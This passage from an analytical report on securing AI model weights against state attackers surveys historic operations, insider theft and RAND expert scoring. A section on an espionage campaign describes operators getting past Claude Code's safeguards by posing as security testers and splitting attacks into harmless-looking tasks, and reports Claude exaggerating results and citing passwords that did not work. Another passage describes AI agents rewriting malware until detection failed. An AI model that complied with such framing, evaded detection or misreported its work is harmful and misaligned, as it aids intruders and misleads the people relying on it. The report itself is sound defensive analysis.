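| Fast16 | False results in nuclear simulations | The attackers needed believable errors in particular programs | Delay to a nuclear weapon | Up to 21 years | SentinelOne analysed it | About 21 years |
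| Stuxnet | Hidden changes to industrial controllers | The key computers were offline | About 1,000 centrifuges | At least 31 months | VirusBlokAda reported it | Nearly three years |
| Flame | An unpublished way to forge a signature | Unclear, since public tools might have worked | Secrets, mostly from Iran | Two to five years | Iran's emergency team and two laboratories found it | Two to five years, but a better public method existed by 2009 |
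| Triangulation | An undocumented feature of Apple's chips | The victims were security experts | Kaspersky's knowledge of other operations | About four years | Kaspersky monitored its own Wi-Fi | Up to four years |

*Delays run from the earliest known or suspected use to the first public analysis.*

RAND describes OC5 teams as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge and says states have developed new kinds of attack "years or decades" before others discovered them. Of these four cases, only fast16 comes close to decades.

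A method can stay unknown to the public for years even if the attackers weren't far ahead in skill. The public took 21 years to learn of fast16's method partly because hardly anyone else had a reason to falsify simulations of nuclear weapons. Outside experts might have developed it much sooner if they had tried. The more general idea, code written to sabotage one physical process, became public with Stuxnet in 2010, five years after fast16. Flame's method also stayed secret for years, but its makers had no measurable lead over academic cryptographers, who had published a more efficient one.

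Other people also knew about two of the four zero-days that Stuxnet used. Symantec's timeline shows that another malicious program was already using one in November 2008, and that a security magazine published details of a second in April 2009. Microsoft patched neither until 2010. eWeek's *Stuxnet Worm* likewise lists three true zero-days and a fourth flaw that someone had mentioned publicly.

The attackers were most clearly ahead in their knowledge of particular targets. They knew how the Natanz plant arranged its controllers, which simulation software a weapons programme used and what an undocumented part of an Apple chip could do. Someone stealing model weights would need similar knowledge of how a particular developer stores its weights and which alarms protect them. General hacking skill wouldn't provide that knowledge, but a careless partner might, as Mercor did for the group that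 reached Claude Mythos Preview.

### What became of Triangulation's tools

The people behind Triangulation lost some valuable exploits when Kaspersky exposed the operation, but someone kept developing the tools and was able to replace what was lost. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits forming five complete chains. Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of these exploits was an updated version of one from Triangulation. The kit also contained two exploits written after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, and its code recognised Apple chips that came out in late 2023. All of this used the same underlying framework.

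Google tracked Coruna through three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using it against a few chosen people. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on Ukrainian websites, including online shops and local services, where it attacked selected visitors. At the end of the year, criminals in China put it on fake financial websites and attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, to steal cryptocurrency. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026). iVerify also saw similarities between Coruna and tools from groups linked to the US government.

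Coruna shows that advanced tools can end up being used against ordinary people. But in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple patched the newest browser flaw that Coruna exploited. After that, the kit worked only against people who hadn't updated their phones, so under Axelrod and Iliev's rule its owners had little reason to save it for later.

Coruna took years to build, but its code stopped if a phone was in Lockdown Mode, a simple setting that Apple offers to people at high risk. The exploits may not have worked in that mode, or the developers may have wanted to avoid cautious users who might notice the exploits and capture them.

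A newer kit called DarkSword fits less well with the idea that states carefully save their advanced tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had been using it since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. So many groups had the kit that none of them could have kept it in reserve for long.

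### Whether scarce tools go to valuable targets

The four older operations seem to fit the rule that states save scarce tools for high stakes, but they are a weak test of it because we often judge the stakes from the tool. Symantec reasoned that Stuxnet's target was probably valuable because the attackers had put so many resources into reaching it. We have separate evidence that the stakes were high at Natanz, since governments had argued about Iran's enrichment for years. But Flame's victims included private companies, educational institutions and individuals, and nobody outside the operation can say how valuable most of them were.

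A list of such operations made in March 2026 would have left out fast16, because SentinelOne hadn't published its analysis yet. The table still leaves out operations that have stayed secret for 30 years, so the real delays are probably longer than those it shows.

The victims on the list were also unusually good at detecting break-ins. Kaspersky monitored its own network closely enough to notice a few iPhones behaving strangely, and FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation after noticing one unfamiliar phone. If the attackers also used Triangulation's exploits against a hundred firms with weaker monitoring, those firms may never have found out. It would then look as if the attackers saved their best tools for security companies, but only because those companies were the victims able to detect them.

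### Whether an AI developer is a similar target

The case that a state would value a frontier model this highly is fairly strong. Anthropic reports that models keep getting better at simulated intelligence and weapons tasks. A model that finds software flaws could also help replace the exploits used to steal it. Suppose the theft uses up four exploits, and the stolen model doubles the output of a research team that finds 15 a year, about as many as RAND's anonymous supplier acquired. The extra exploits would replace the four in a little over three months.

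A state would gain less from stealing a model if it could get a similar one elsewhere. Anthropic found that the models anyone can download are behind the frontier but often still capable enough to cause concern, and it expects even models well short of the frontier to have military uses. A stolen model also goes out of date, perhaps within months, because developers keep releasing better ones. By contrast, Iran had no free substitute for its centrifuges, and the ones Stuxnet destroyed were permanently lost.

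An AI developer is also much easier to reach than Natanz was. RAND notes that developers normally have to keep their models available online, which limits how far they can isolate the weights. Their staff and partners need access every day, and at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked. A state that could get in with a stolen password would have no reason to develop a tool like Stuxnet.

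Stealing a model's weights could require a harder final step than Stuxnet or fast16 did. Both did their damage inside the victim's network and didn't need to send anything back, while a thief has to copy out terabytes past people watching for such transfers. RAND also notes that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that returns answers but not the weight files. The thief would then have to get around that interface, and a stolen password alone might not be enough.

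Triangulation is probably the closest precedent for an attack on an AI developer. Kaspersky was a private technology company with expert staff, and the attackers reached it through phones that its employees carried to work. Spyware on an AI researcher's phone could pick up login codes, messages and nearby conversations, although the phone won't contain a frontier model's weights. If a state mainly wants to know how a developer trains its models, a few months of those conversations might be more useful than the weights.

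## Spies, intercepted hardware and operations at close range

A state can find out what an AI researcher is working on without hacking a phone. It can recruit a colleague, sell the company rigged equipment, or mount a close-access operation, which needs a person or device physically near the target. These methods are older than company computer networks, but they rarely appear in breach statistics.

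Mandiant and Verizon mostly learn about break-ins from victims' logs, ransom demands and public notices. An employee who photographs a screen or repeats what he heard in a meeting produces none of these. A company that suspects a foreign spy is also likely to call the FBI or another counterintelligence service, and these services publish few of their cases. The public usually hears about other cases through a trial, a leak or an expulsion, sometimes decades later.

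### The cipher company that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly took over the company on 12 June 1970, each taking half the shares. The two agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes and read customers' messages. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

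Crypto AG sold machines to some 120 countries over its history, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). In the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of all the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed came from these machines. The CIA's classified history called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald.

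The customers had no break-in to detect. Their machines encrypted and delivered messages as promised, so there was nothing odd in the logs. Iran did become suspicious, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, according to Coffee or Die. After his release he claimed publicly that the machines were rigged, and the company fired him. Despite his accusation, the CIA kept the company until 2018, and the full story came out only in 2020, when journalists obtained the classified history.

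The SVR broke into SolarWinds, an honest supplier that might have kept it out with better defences. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, so good defences there would only have protected the CIA's secret. Customers would therefore learn nothing useful from reviewing the security of a supplier whose owner is the attacker, and checking who owns the company doesn't help much if the owners hide behind someone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods for stealing research know-how from AI developers, including the use of front companies.

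A state could also tamper with an honest manufacturer's equipment on its way to the customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought that attackers at OC1 or OC2 would find it much harder to compromise hardware than to poison software, because compromising hardware takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-term presence. Tampered hardware is therefore a more plausible capability for a state to hold in reserve than poisoned software packages, which North Korean hackers and criminals have both produced. An AI data centre also contains far more chips and network devices than its owner could take apart and inspect.

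### From a car in The Hague to a neighbour's computer

In 2018 Russian military intelligence, the GRU, sent a team to The Hague to break into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Wi-Fi signals don't carry far, so the team had to work from nearby, and it hid its equipment in the trunk of a car, according to TechSpot. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes two hackers from the GRU's Unit 26165 and two other officers who supported them on the ground. American prosecutors allege that another member of the unit did reconnaissance for them remotely.

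Dutch intelligence caught the GRU team, a risk the hackers would not have run by sending deceptive emails from Moscow. They had allegedly planned to go on to the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, so the GRU lost a second operation as well as the first. The officers were also publicly named, which presumably made them much less useful abroad.

Four years later, hackers from the same service got onto the Wi-Fi of an organisation in Washington, D.C., without going there. Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024), in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, described the case for the security company Volexity. Help Net Security's *Faraway Russian hackers breached US organization via Wi-Fi* (2024) sets out the steps:

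1. The hackers sprayed passwords at the organisation's public login pages and found some that worked, but MFA stopped them from logging in.
2. The organisation's Wi-Fi asked only for a username and password. The hackers had both but were too far away to connect.
3. They broke into a nearby organisation, using stolen passwords for its remote-access service, which had no MFA.
4. There they looked for a computer that was connected to the network by cable and also had a Wi-Fi adapter.
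5. They used that adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi with one of the passwords they had guessed.

The neighbour's computer served the same purpose as the car in The Hague. Volexity, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*, said this amounted to a close-access operation without the risk that anyone would identify or detain the operator. TechSpot calls the method an evolution of the GRU's earlier ones. The failure in The Hague may have led the GRU to change its approach, but two cases can't establish that, and the GRU may still send teams where it has no suitable neighbour to hack.

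The hackers also broke into a third organisation nearby and used its Wi-Fi to reach the other two. After the target removed them, they came back through its guest Wi-Fi, which it hadn't fully separated from its main network. They wanted information from people who worked on Ukraine, and this was just before Russia invaded.

The neighbour had no contract with the target and held none of its data, so no review of suppliers would have included it, and the target could not make it use MFA. An AI developer in a shared building or on a busy street has neighbours like this too. The developer can reduce this risk itself by requiring a second proof of identity, or a certificate on each device, before anyone joins its Wi-Fi.

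The case also suggests that when a target closes only some of its easy routes, hackers may look for another. MFA blocked the guessed passwords on the public login pages, so the hackers looked for somewhere else to use them. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) records that the group also exploited a zero-day in this campaign, so it had a more advanced capability. But the zero-day seems to have served a later step and may not have offered another way in.

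Breach statistics would show little of this. The hackers used Windows' own tools and, according to Volexity, moved between organisations without malware. The investigation took a month and a half, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. Volexity could link the hackers to the GRU only in 2024, after Microsoft described a tool that the group had used elsewhere. Before then, an analyst could have recorded the case as an unknown attacker using stolen passwords.

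### What Linwei Ding took from Google

A state doesn't have to break in remotely if it has someone inside. Symantec thought a recruited agent might have carried Stuxnet towards its target, and North Korea places its own workers in foreign companies. The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer was committed by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, although the courts have not found that any state was behind it.

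Ding took documents about the chips, networking and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI models. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that drew on the trial evidence, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The copying removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software checked for. He uploaded the first 129 files in May 2022, the month he spoke to the chairman of a Chinese startup that later hired him. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

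Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If one in 10,000 harmless events had set off an alarm, investigators would have had about 600 false alarms to check every day. They did notice 66 of Ding's files in early December 2023 and questioned him by video call while he was in China raising money for his own company. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

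Google also had badge records that placed Ding at the office and network records that showed his laptop connecting from China, but it didn't compare them. Ding had asked an intern to swipe his badge so that he would seem to be at work. Google discovered the extent of the theft only after someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented his startup to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

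In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires the thief to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cited his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China match international levels of computing power. It also said he had meant to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities.

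The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions in August but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He said the evidence merely suggested that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors had not shown that Ding passed the files to anyone.

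Even if the espionage convictions had stood, they would not have established that China ordered the theft. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the law doesn't require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, according to Courthouse News. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding. These sanctions add little to what the trial established, because a government can impose them without proving a case to a jury.

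Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and is appealing his conviction, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it went on for a year and a half before Google, which has far more security staff than most companies, noticed anything.

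Ding's need for investors exposed him. He had to advertise on stage what he could build, which an agent working for an intelligence service would never have to do. An intelligence service would also have been better placed to use the documents. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them, but a state could give them to engineers who already had most of what else they needed. Google may have improved its monitoring since 2023, so the case is better evidence of what a careful agent could have done then than of what one could do now.

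### Why rare operations can still threaten a few companies

| Case | People near the target | Targets | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The supplier's own staff | Some 120 countries | Journalists obtained a secret CIA history |
| The Hague | Four officers | One, with another allegedly planned | Dutch intelligence caught the team |
| Washington | None | One, reached through its neighbours | The target's investigators noticed the theft of password data |
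| Google | One employee | One | An outsider reported his presentation |

Operations like the one in The Hague are probably rare. One hacker can send a deceptive email to a thousand organisations in an afternoon, but an intelligence service can't send four officers to each of them, and every trip risks exposing the officers. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the state has a lot to lose by acting, so it should wait until the stakes are high.

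This offers little reassurance to a company that a state badly wants to steal from. Suppose a state runs 50 close-access operations a year and is interested in 5,000 organisations. If it chose at random, each would have a 1 percent chance of being targeted in a given year, but a state would choose the most valuable ones. Only a handful of companies are leading AI developers, and if they were among the state's top 50 targets, it could attack all of them every year without running more operations.

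The four cases also differ too much for a single estimate of the money, work and risk involved. The Crypto AG operation took years of work, but that work was spread over many countries and brought in money from them. The Washington operation needed nobody on site. Recruiting an employee shifts most of the personal risk from the state's officers to the employee, who is the one likely to go to prison. A state might therefore be much more willing to pay an insider than to send a team.

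### Staff, offices and data centres

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how an attacker could steal an AI developer's "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who stole a year's worth of them could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing.

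The experts at RAND's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They included bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates, as well as employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They rated these methods as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. The experts specialised in AI and in software and hardware security, so some may have known about spying mostly secondhand. Their view is still plausible for research know-how, because a listener needs no technical skill to pick up a secret that fits in a few sentences.

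If they are right, only part of a state's human intelligence belongs to its hidden reserve. Buying a researcher a drink is about as easy as sending a deceptive email. But an agent who spends three years earning promotion to a team with access to the weights is as scarce as a good zero-day and harder to replace. Patching and MFA stop neither method, because the researcher and the agent both have authorized access to the information.

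A visitor to an office can read a screen, and a microphone can pick up a meeting. Researchers also work in homes, shared offices and conference venues, where the developer has less control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider watching and listening a serious threat to know-how on their own, but only one step in a much more complicated operation to steal weights. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, but someone who watches an engineer type might learn a password or where the weights are stored.

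Physical access to a data centre could solve the thief's hardest problem, which is getting the data out unnoticed. Sending terabytes over the network may set off alarms, but a drive that holds as much fits in a pocket, and network monitoring can't detect someone carrying it out of the building. RAND's list of methods includes removing storage devices, accessing machines directly and even an armed break-in. The thief would still have to get past the guards, find the right machines and defeat any encryption on the drives. A technician with a badge could walk past the guards and might already know which machines to look for.

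Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means that each employee can see only the secrets needed for their work. Google did some of this. When Ding tried to open a series of internal documents two days after he resigned, Google's system blocked his access to some of them. Suppose that 500 employees know a developer's complete training method, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away in a year. The chance that at least one gives it away that year is about 39 percent, but it falls to about 2 percent if only 20 employees know the whole method.

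The lower figure assumes that nobody singles those 20 people out. If a state learned who they were and concentrated on them, each would face a much higher risk than 1 in 1,000. For developers that want to withstand OC4 or OC5 operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore describe much harsher measures, including isolated buildings that block stray electronic signals, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these might need a government's help and take years to prepare. They would also make it harder for researchers to exchange ideas, so a developer that protected its secrets this way could end up with fewer new ones.

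## State operations disguised as ordinary intrusions

State hackers who log in with an administrator's password and use the administrator's tools leave much the same records as the administrator would. Their activity can therefore look like an employee's even if the state has no agent inside the company.

State hackers can look like ordinary intruders for several reasons. They may use a public exploit simply because it works, in which case they aren't necessarily hiding anything. They may choose common tools so that defenders don't notice them or can't tell who is responsible. Or they may plant evidence that points to someone else, known as a false flag.

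### Salt Typhoon and old flaws

Salt Typhoon is the usual name for Chinese state hackers who have been breaking into telephone and internet companies since at least 2021. The FBI put the total at more than 600 companies in over 80 countries, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025).

In NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries reported that the hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, one of them from 2018, and that nobody had seen them use a zero-day. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security research team, found signs of an exploited Cisco flaw in only one of its cases. In all the others, the hackers had logged in with stolen credentials. Cisco has an interest in blaming stolen credentials rather than its products, but both accounts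 describe easy routes.

Neither account shows whether Salt Typhoon has zero-days. The agencies call the hackers' initial access a "critical information gap", and Cisco doesn't know how they obtained all of the passwords. As with BRICKSTORM, a login with a valid password may be only the earliest step that left a trace.

The group did write at least one tool of its own. Cisco Talos found JumbledPath, which recorded traffic on a distant router through a chain of other devices and tried to wipe the logs along the way. Talos also saw an unidentified and apparently unrelated attacker exploiting the same 2018 flaw. A company that found only that exploit on its equipment couldn't have told which of the two had broken in.

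### How Volt Typhoon avoided notice

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, seems to choose common tools mainly to stay hidden. American agencies reported in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems, and the agencies were highly confident that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. It typically worked like this:

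1. It studied the organisation in advance, including its IT staff and its users' normal habits.
2. It broke into a firewall, router or similar device that faced the internet, through a known flaw or a zero-day.
3. It obtained an administrator's password, in one case from the firewall itself, and came in through the company's own remote-access service.
4. It used a Windows backup feature to copy the database of everyone's scrambled passwords, which Windows normally locks, and probably cracked them on its own computers.
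5. It then did very little except return for fresh passwords. It probably copied one victim's database from three servers over four years.

After the break-in, most of what the hackers did resembled an administrator's work. They deleted selected logs, and may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. Fordham Now reports that in January 2024 Joyce, by then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said Chinese intruders in American infrastructure weren't using traditional malware, so antivirus programs had nothing to detect. He said machine learning helped to find them because the accounts they used behaved differently from those of normal staff.

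Volt Typhoon is unusually direct evidence that a group can have better tools than it normally uses. CISA and its partners write that the group often relies on public exploit code but is also "adept at discovering and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities".

Living off the land probably hides an intruder who is lying in wait better than it hides one who is stealing model weights. Volt Typhoon mostly kept quiet and took fairly small files, whereas someone stealing weights has to send out terabytes. Moving the weights between the developer's own machines might attract less notice, since its engineers may do that routinely.

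The group also hid the origin of its traffic by routing it through hacked home and office routers. Britain's NCSC believes that most China-linked groups now use such networks, and that several groups may share one. Some networks also carry the traffic of legitimate customers. An investigator who traces an intrusion to a shared network therefore still has several suspects. Shutting a network down may not help for long. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group built a new network after an American crackdown on its earlier one.

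### Turla's use of Iranian tools

Turla, a group with suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service, made its attacks look Iranian, though this may not have been its main purpose. In late 2017 and early 2018 the NCSC warned about two implants Turla was using, Neuron and Nautilus. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) corrected part of that account. After studying more victims, the NCSC and the NSA had concluded that the implants were very likely Iranian, and that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla was using them.

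Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' own servers. It took lists of their victims, records of what their operators typed and the code for building their tools. It tried the Iranians' implants on organisations it had already broken into, then used them against new ones. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for a backdoor the Iranians might have left, and seems to have used the ones it found to get in. The scanning suggests the two groups weren't cooperating, since a partner could have told Turla where the backdoors were.

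According to the NCSC, Turla did this to serve its own intelligence needs. Taking over another group's access saved Turla the work of breaking in and left misleading evidence with no extra effort. In some cases, an implant was installed from an IP address linked to Iran and later used from one linked to Turla. An investigator with only the early or only the later records would have blamed only Iran or only Russia, respectively, though both were involved.

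Computer Weekly reports that the investigation took two years. Two of the world's best-equipped agencies needed that long to work out whose tools Turla was using, even though they already knew the group was involved.

### The forged trace in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 malware called Olympic Destroyer temporarily disabled computer systems at the Winter Olympics in South Korea before the opening ceremony, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). The malware contained a clue that pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

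The clue was a Rich header, a hidden list of build tools and their versions that Microsoft's programming tools add to a Windows program. The part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files had exactly the same Rich header as an earlier Lazarus program. An investigator could reasonably have concluded that the same people had built both.

Kaspersky's researchers checked the list against the program itself. According to the list, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. Someone must have copied the list from the Lazarus program.

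The researchers then found another version of the file-eraser whose header looked genuine. Its timestamp was less than two hours after an attack on hotels near the Games. Its makers had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down, so they were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

Other clues implicated different attackers. SecurityWeek reported possible links to APT28, the Russian group behind the Wi-Fi break-in in Washington, and to Chinese hackers. This mixture was itself suspicious. Within days, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that the attack might be a false flag.

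Exposing the forgery removed the strongest evidence against North Korea but didn't identify the forgers, because anyone with a copy of the Lazarus program could have copied its header. The forgery failed because of an avoidable mistake. If the forgers had built their program with the old version of Visual Studio, the header might have matched it.

### An espionage campaign run with Claude

A group can also run a capable operation without writing its own malware. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful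 intrusions. If that means about five, the group succeeded against about one target in six.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

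The group relied overwhelmingly on free, public security-testing tools. The code it wrote itself mostly connected these tools to Claude. A victim who examined the tools would have found the same scanners and password crackers that professional testers and amateurs use, and might have rated the attacker low on RAND's scale. Anthropic could see the whole campaign because the hackers were using its service, but each victim could see only its own part. Anthropic didn't publish its reasons for blaming the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check that part of its account.

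Because AI now helps attackers of every kind, sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Suppose that states are behind 10 percent of intrusions, and that state intrusions were once ten times as likely as others to be skilled campaigns against many victims. The chance that a state was behind such a campaign would have been 53 percent. If AI has reduced that ratio from ten to two, the chance is now 18 percent.

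Some state hackers still use custom malware. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that used its own Windows implants, apparently the same SVR hackers who guessed Microsoft's password. When a security product detected an implant, the group's AI agents rewrote it until the product stopped detecting it. Investigators often link operations by finding the same code in them, which will be harder if the code changes each time.

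### How wrong attributions distort the record

Investigators who find common tools may mistake a state operation for crime, or they may recognise the state but wrongly conclude that it is weak. The second mistake would badly underestimate Volt Typhoon, which has also used zero-days.

Recording state operations as crime always lowers the apparent number of state operations, but it can make states look either more or less skilled. Suppose states carry out 30 operations, of which ten, or 33 percent, are highly skilled. If the skilled teams use distinctive malware, investigators might recognise nine of those ten and only five of the other 20. They would count 14 state operations, 64 percent of them highly skilled. But if the skilled teams are the best at looking ordinary, investigators might recognise two of their ten and 15 of the other 20. They would then count 17 state operations, only 12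 percent of them highly skilled.

The evidence here doesn't show which effect is larger. Stuxnet was too distinctive to pass for ordinary crime, whereas Volt Typhoon used much of its skill to avoid leaving recognizable traces. Breach statistics may therefore represent states' most unusual tools fairly well but miss much of their work that looks like ordinary intrusion.

States can also pose as activists. Fordham Now quoted Joyce as saying that they increasingly hide their operations behind "the thin veil of activists' activity", and that seeing through this takes intelligence gathering. A company with only its own logs is unlikely to manage it.

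### What failed disguises can tell us

Known disguises failed for different reasons. Olympic Destroyer's makers left contradictory clues. Agencies recognised Turla's use of Iranian implants only when they compared many victims. T-Mobile's security staff found Salt Typhoon in 2024 after months of searching for suspicious activity, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). A state that avoided contradictions, attacked few victims and chose ones that searched less would presumably stay hidden more often.

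Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Intelligence agencies could try to estimate the number of disguised state operations in a similar way. Suppose one agency uncovers 20 in a year, another uncovers 15, and five appear on both lists. The first agency found a third of the second's cases, so it may have found a third of all cases. That would make 60 in total, including 30 that neither agency found.

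This works only if the agencies search independently and every operation is equally easy to find. If there were another 140 operations that neither agency could detect, the two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 60 when the true number was 200. Agencies that share tips would also find more of the same cases, which would push the estimate down further.

Estimating how long disguises last presents a similar problem. Ablon and Bogart had the owner's list of exploits, so they could account for those that were still secret, but nobody outside the states concerned has a list of disguises that are still working.

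Investigators can set an upper limit on how many known attacks were disguised state operations. If they know of 100 attacks and are sure who carried out 60, at most 40 can be state operations that passed for something else. Google's 48 unattributed zero-days set a limit of this kind. Investigators can't set one for intrusions like Volt Typhoon's, because the victim may not know that anyone broke in.

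## Expert judgement and controlled tests of defences

Nobody can count the intrusions that no victim has noticed, but researchers can learn something about attackers without waiting for an intrusion. They can ask people who know how states operate, or attack a network with its owner's permission and see what works.

### How RAND's experts scored 38 methods of theft

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 report on model weights. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four more used to. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The people best placed to know about secret state operations were therefore probably a small minority.

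The experts scored the feasibility of 38 ways of getting closer to a developer's weights, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for attackers at each level from OC1 to OC5. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND then showed them its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. People who have seen a tentative score often settle close to it, so some of the final agreement may come from having seen RAND's scores.

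RAND included most methods because it found evidence that someone had used them. It also included some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts said had been used in real cases, though the evidence wasn't public. These experts' statements are the nearest thing in RAND's report to direct testimony about capabilities that states keep hidden. Readers can't check the statements, and several experts may have heard about the same case. But without such testimony, RAND's list would have left out methods that states had managed to hide.

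Each score estimates the chance that a single operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with SL1 defences. It also reflects whether the attackers would accept the cost and risk if stealing the weights required it. A low score can therefore mean either that a state couldn't use the method or that it wouldn't, a distinction that matters when asking what states hold back.

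RAND disregarded expert opinions that existing evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a method was infeasible for a group that had already used it. A known case can prove that a score is too low, but hardly anything can prove that one is too high, because a state that has never been caught using a method may have hidden it well. The rule therefore probably raised the scores, if it had any effect.

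### Agreement about criminals, disagreement about states

The experts agreed much more about attackers at OC1 to OC3 than about those at OC4 and OC5. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting flaws and stealing passwords, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and ways into isolated networks. They were especially divided over access to zero-days at scale and over side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from signals that equipment leaks, such as stray radio waves.

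A single score hides such disagreement. RAND matched each defence to the weakest attackers who scored above 1 for the method that defence counters. The table applies that rule to ten imaginary experts using a strict average, though RAND's own scores were rougher.

| Scores from ten experts | Average, rounded | Does the rule call for a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1 | 1 | No |
| Nine say 1, one says 5 | 1 | No |
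| Five say 1, five say 5 | 3 | Yes |
| All say 3 | 3 | Yes |

In the second row, the one expert who disagrees might be the only one who has seen classified cases. In the third row, none of the ten experts holds the opinion that the score of 3 represents.

The defences RAND lists for SL1 to SL3 therefore have firmer support than those for SL4 and SL5. A developer that adopted every SL4 measure would be following the best public advice, but no one has shown that this advice is enough against an OC4 operation.

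RAND warned that its scores might be too low because its experts couldn't score methods they had never heard of. Many security experts don't know about some tools that anyone can buy, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The disagreement about human intelligence is odd, because the experts at RAND's later workshop on research know-how consistently ranked it as the top threat. The two groups may have differed because they were judging different thefts, or because a small panel's results can depend on which experts are on it.

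### What a red team can establish

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation with its permission, usually without warning its ordinary security staff. In 2024 CISA published an account of a red team exercise it had run against an American federal agency in 2023. The team got into one part of the network through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw, and into the Windows part through a deceptive email. It then used unsecured administrator passwords to take full control of the Windows network. The agency's defenders noticed nothing for about five months.

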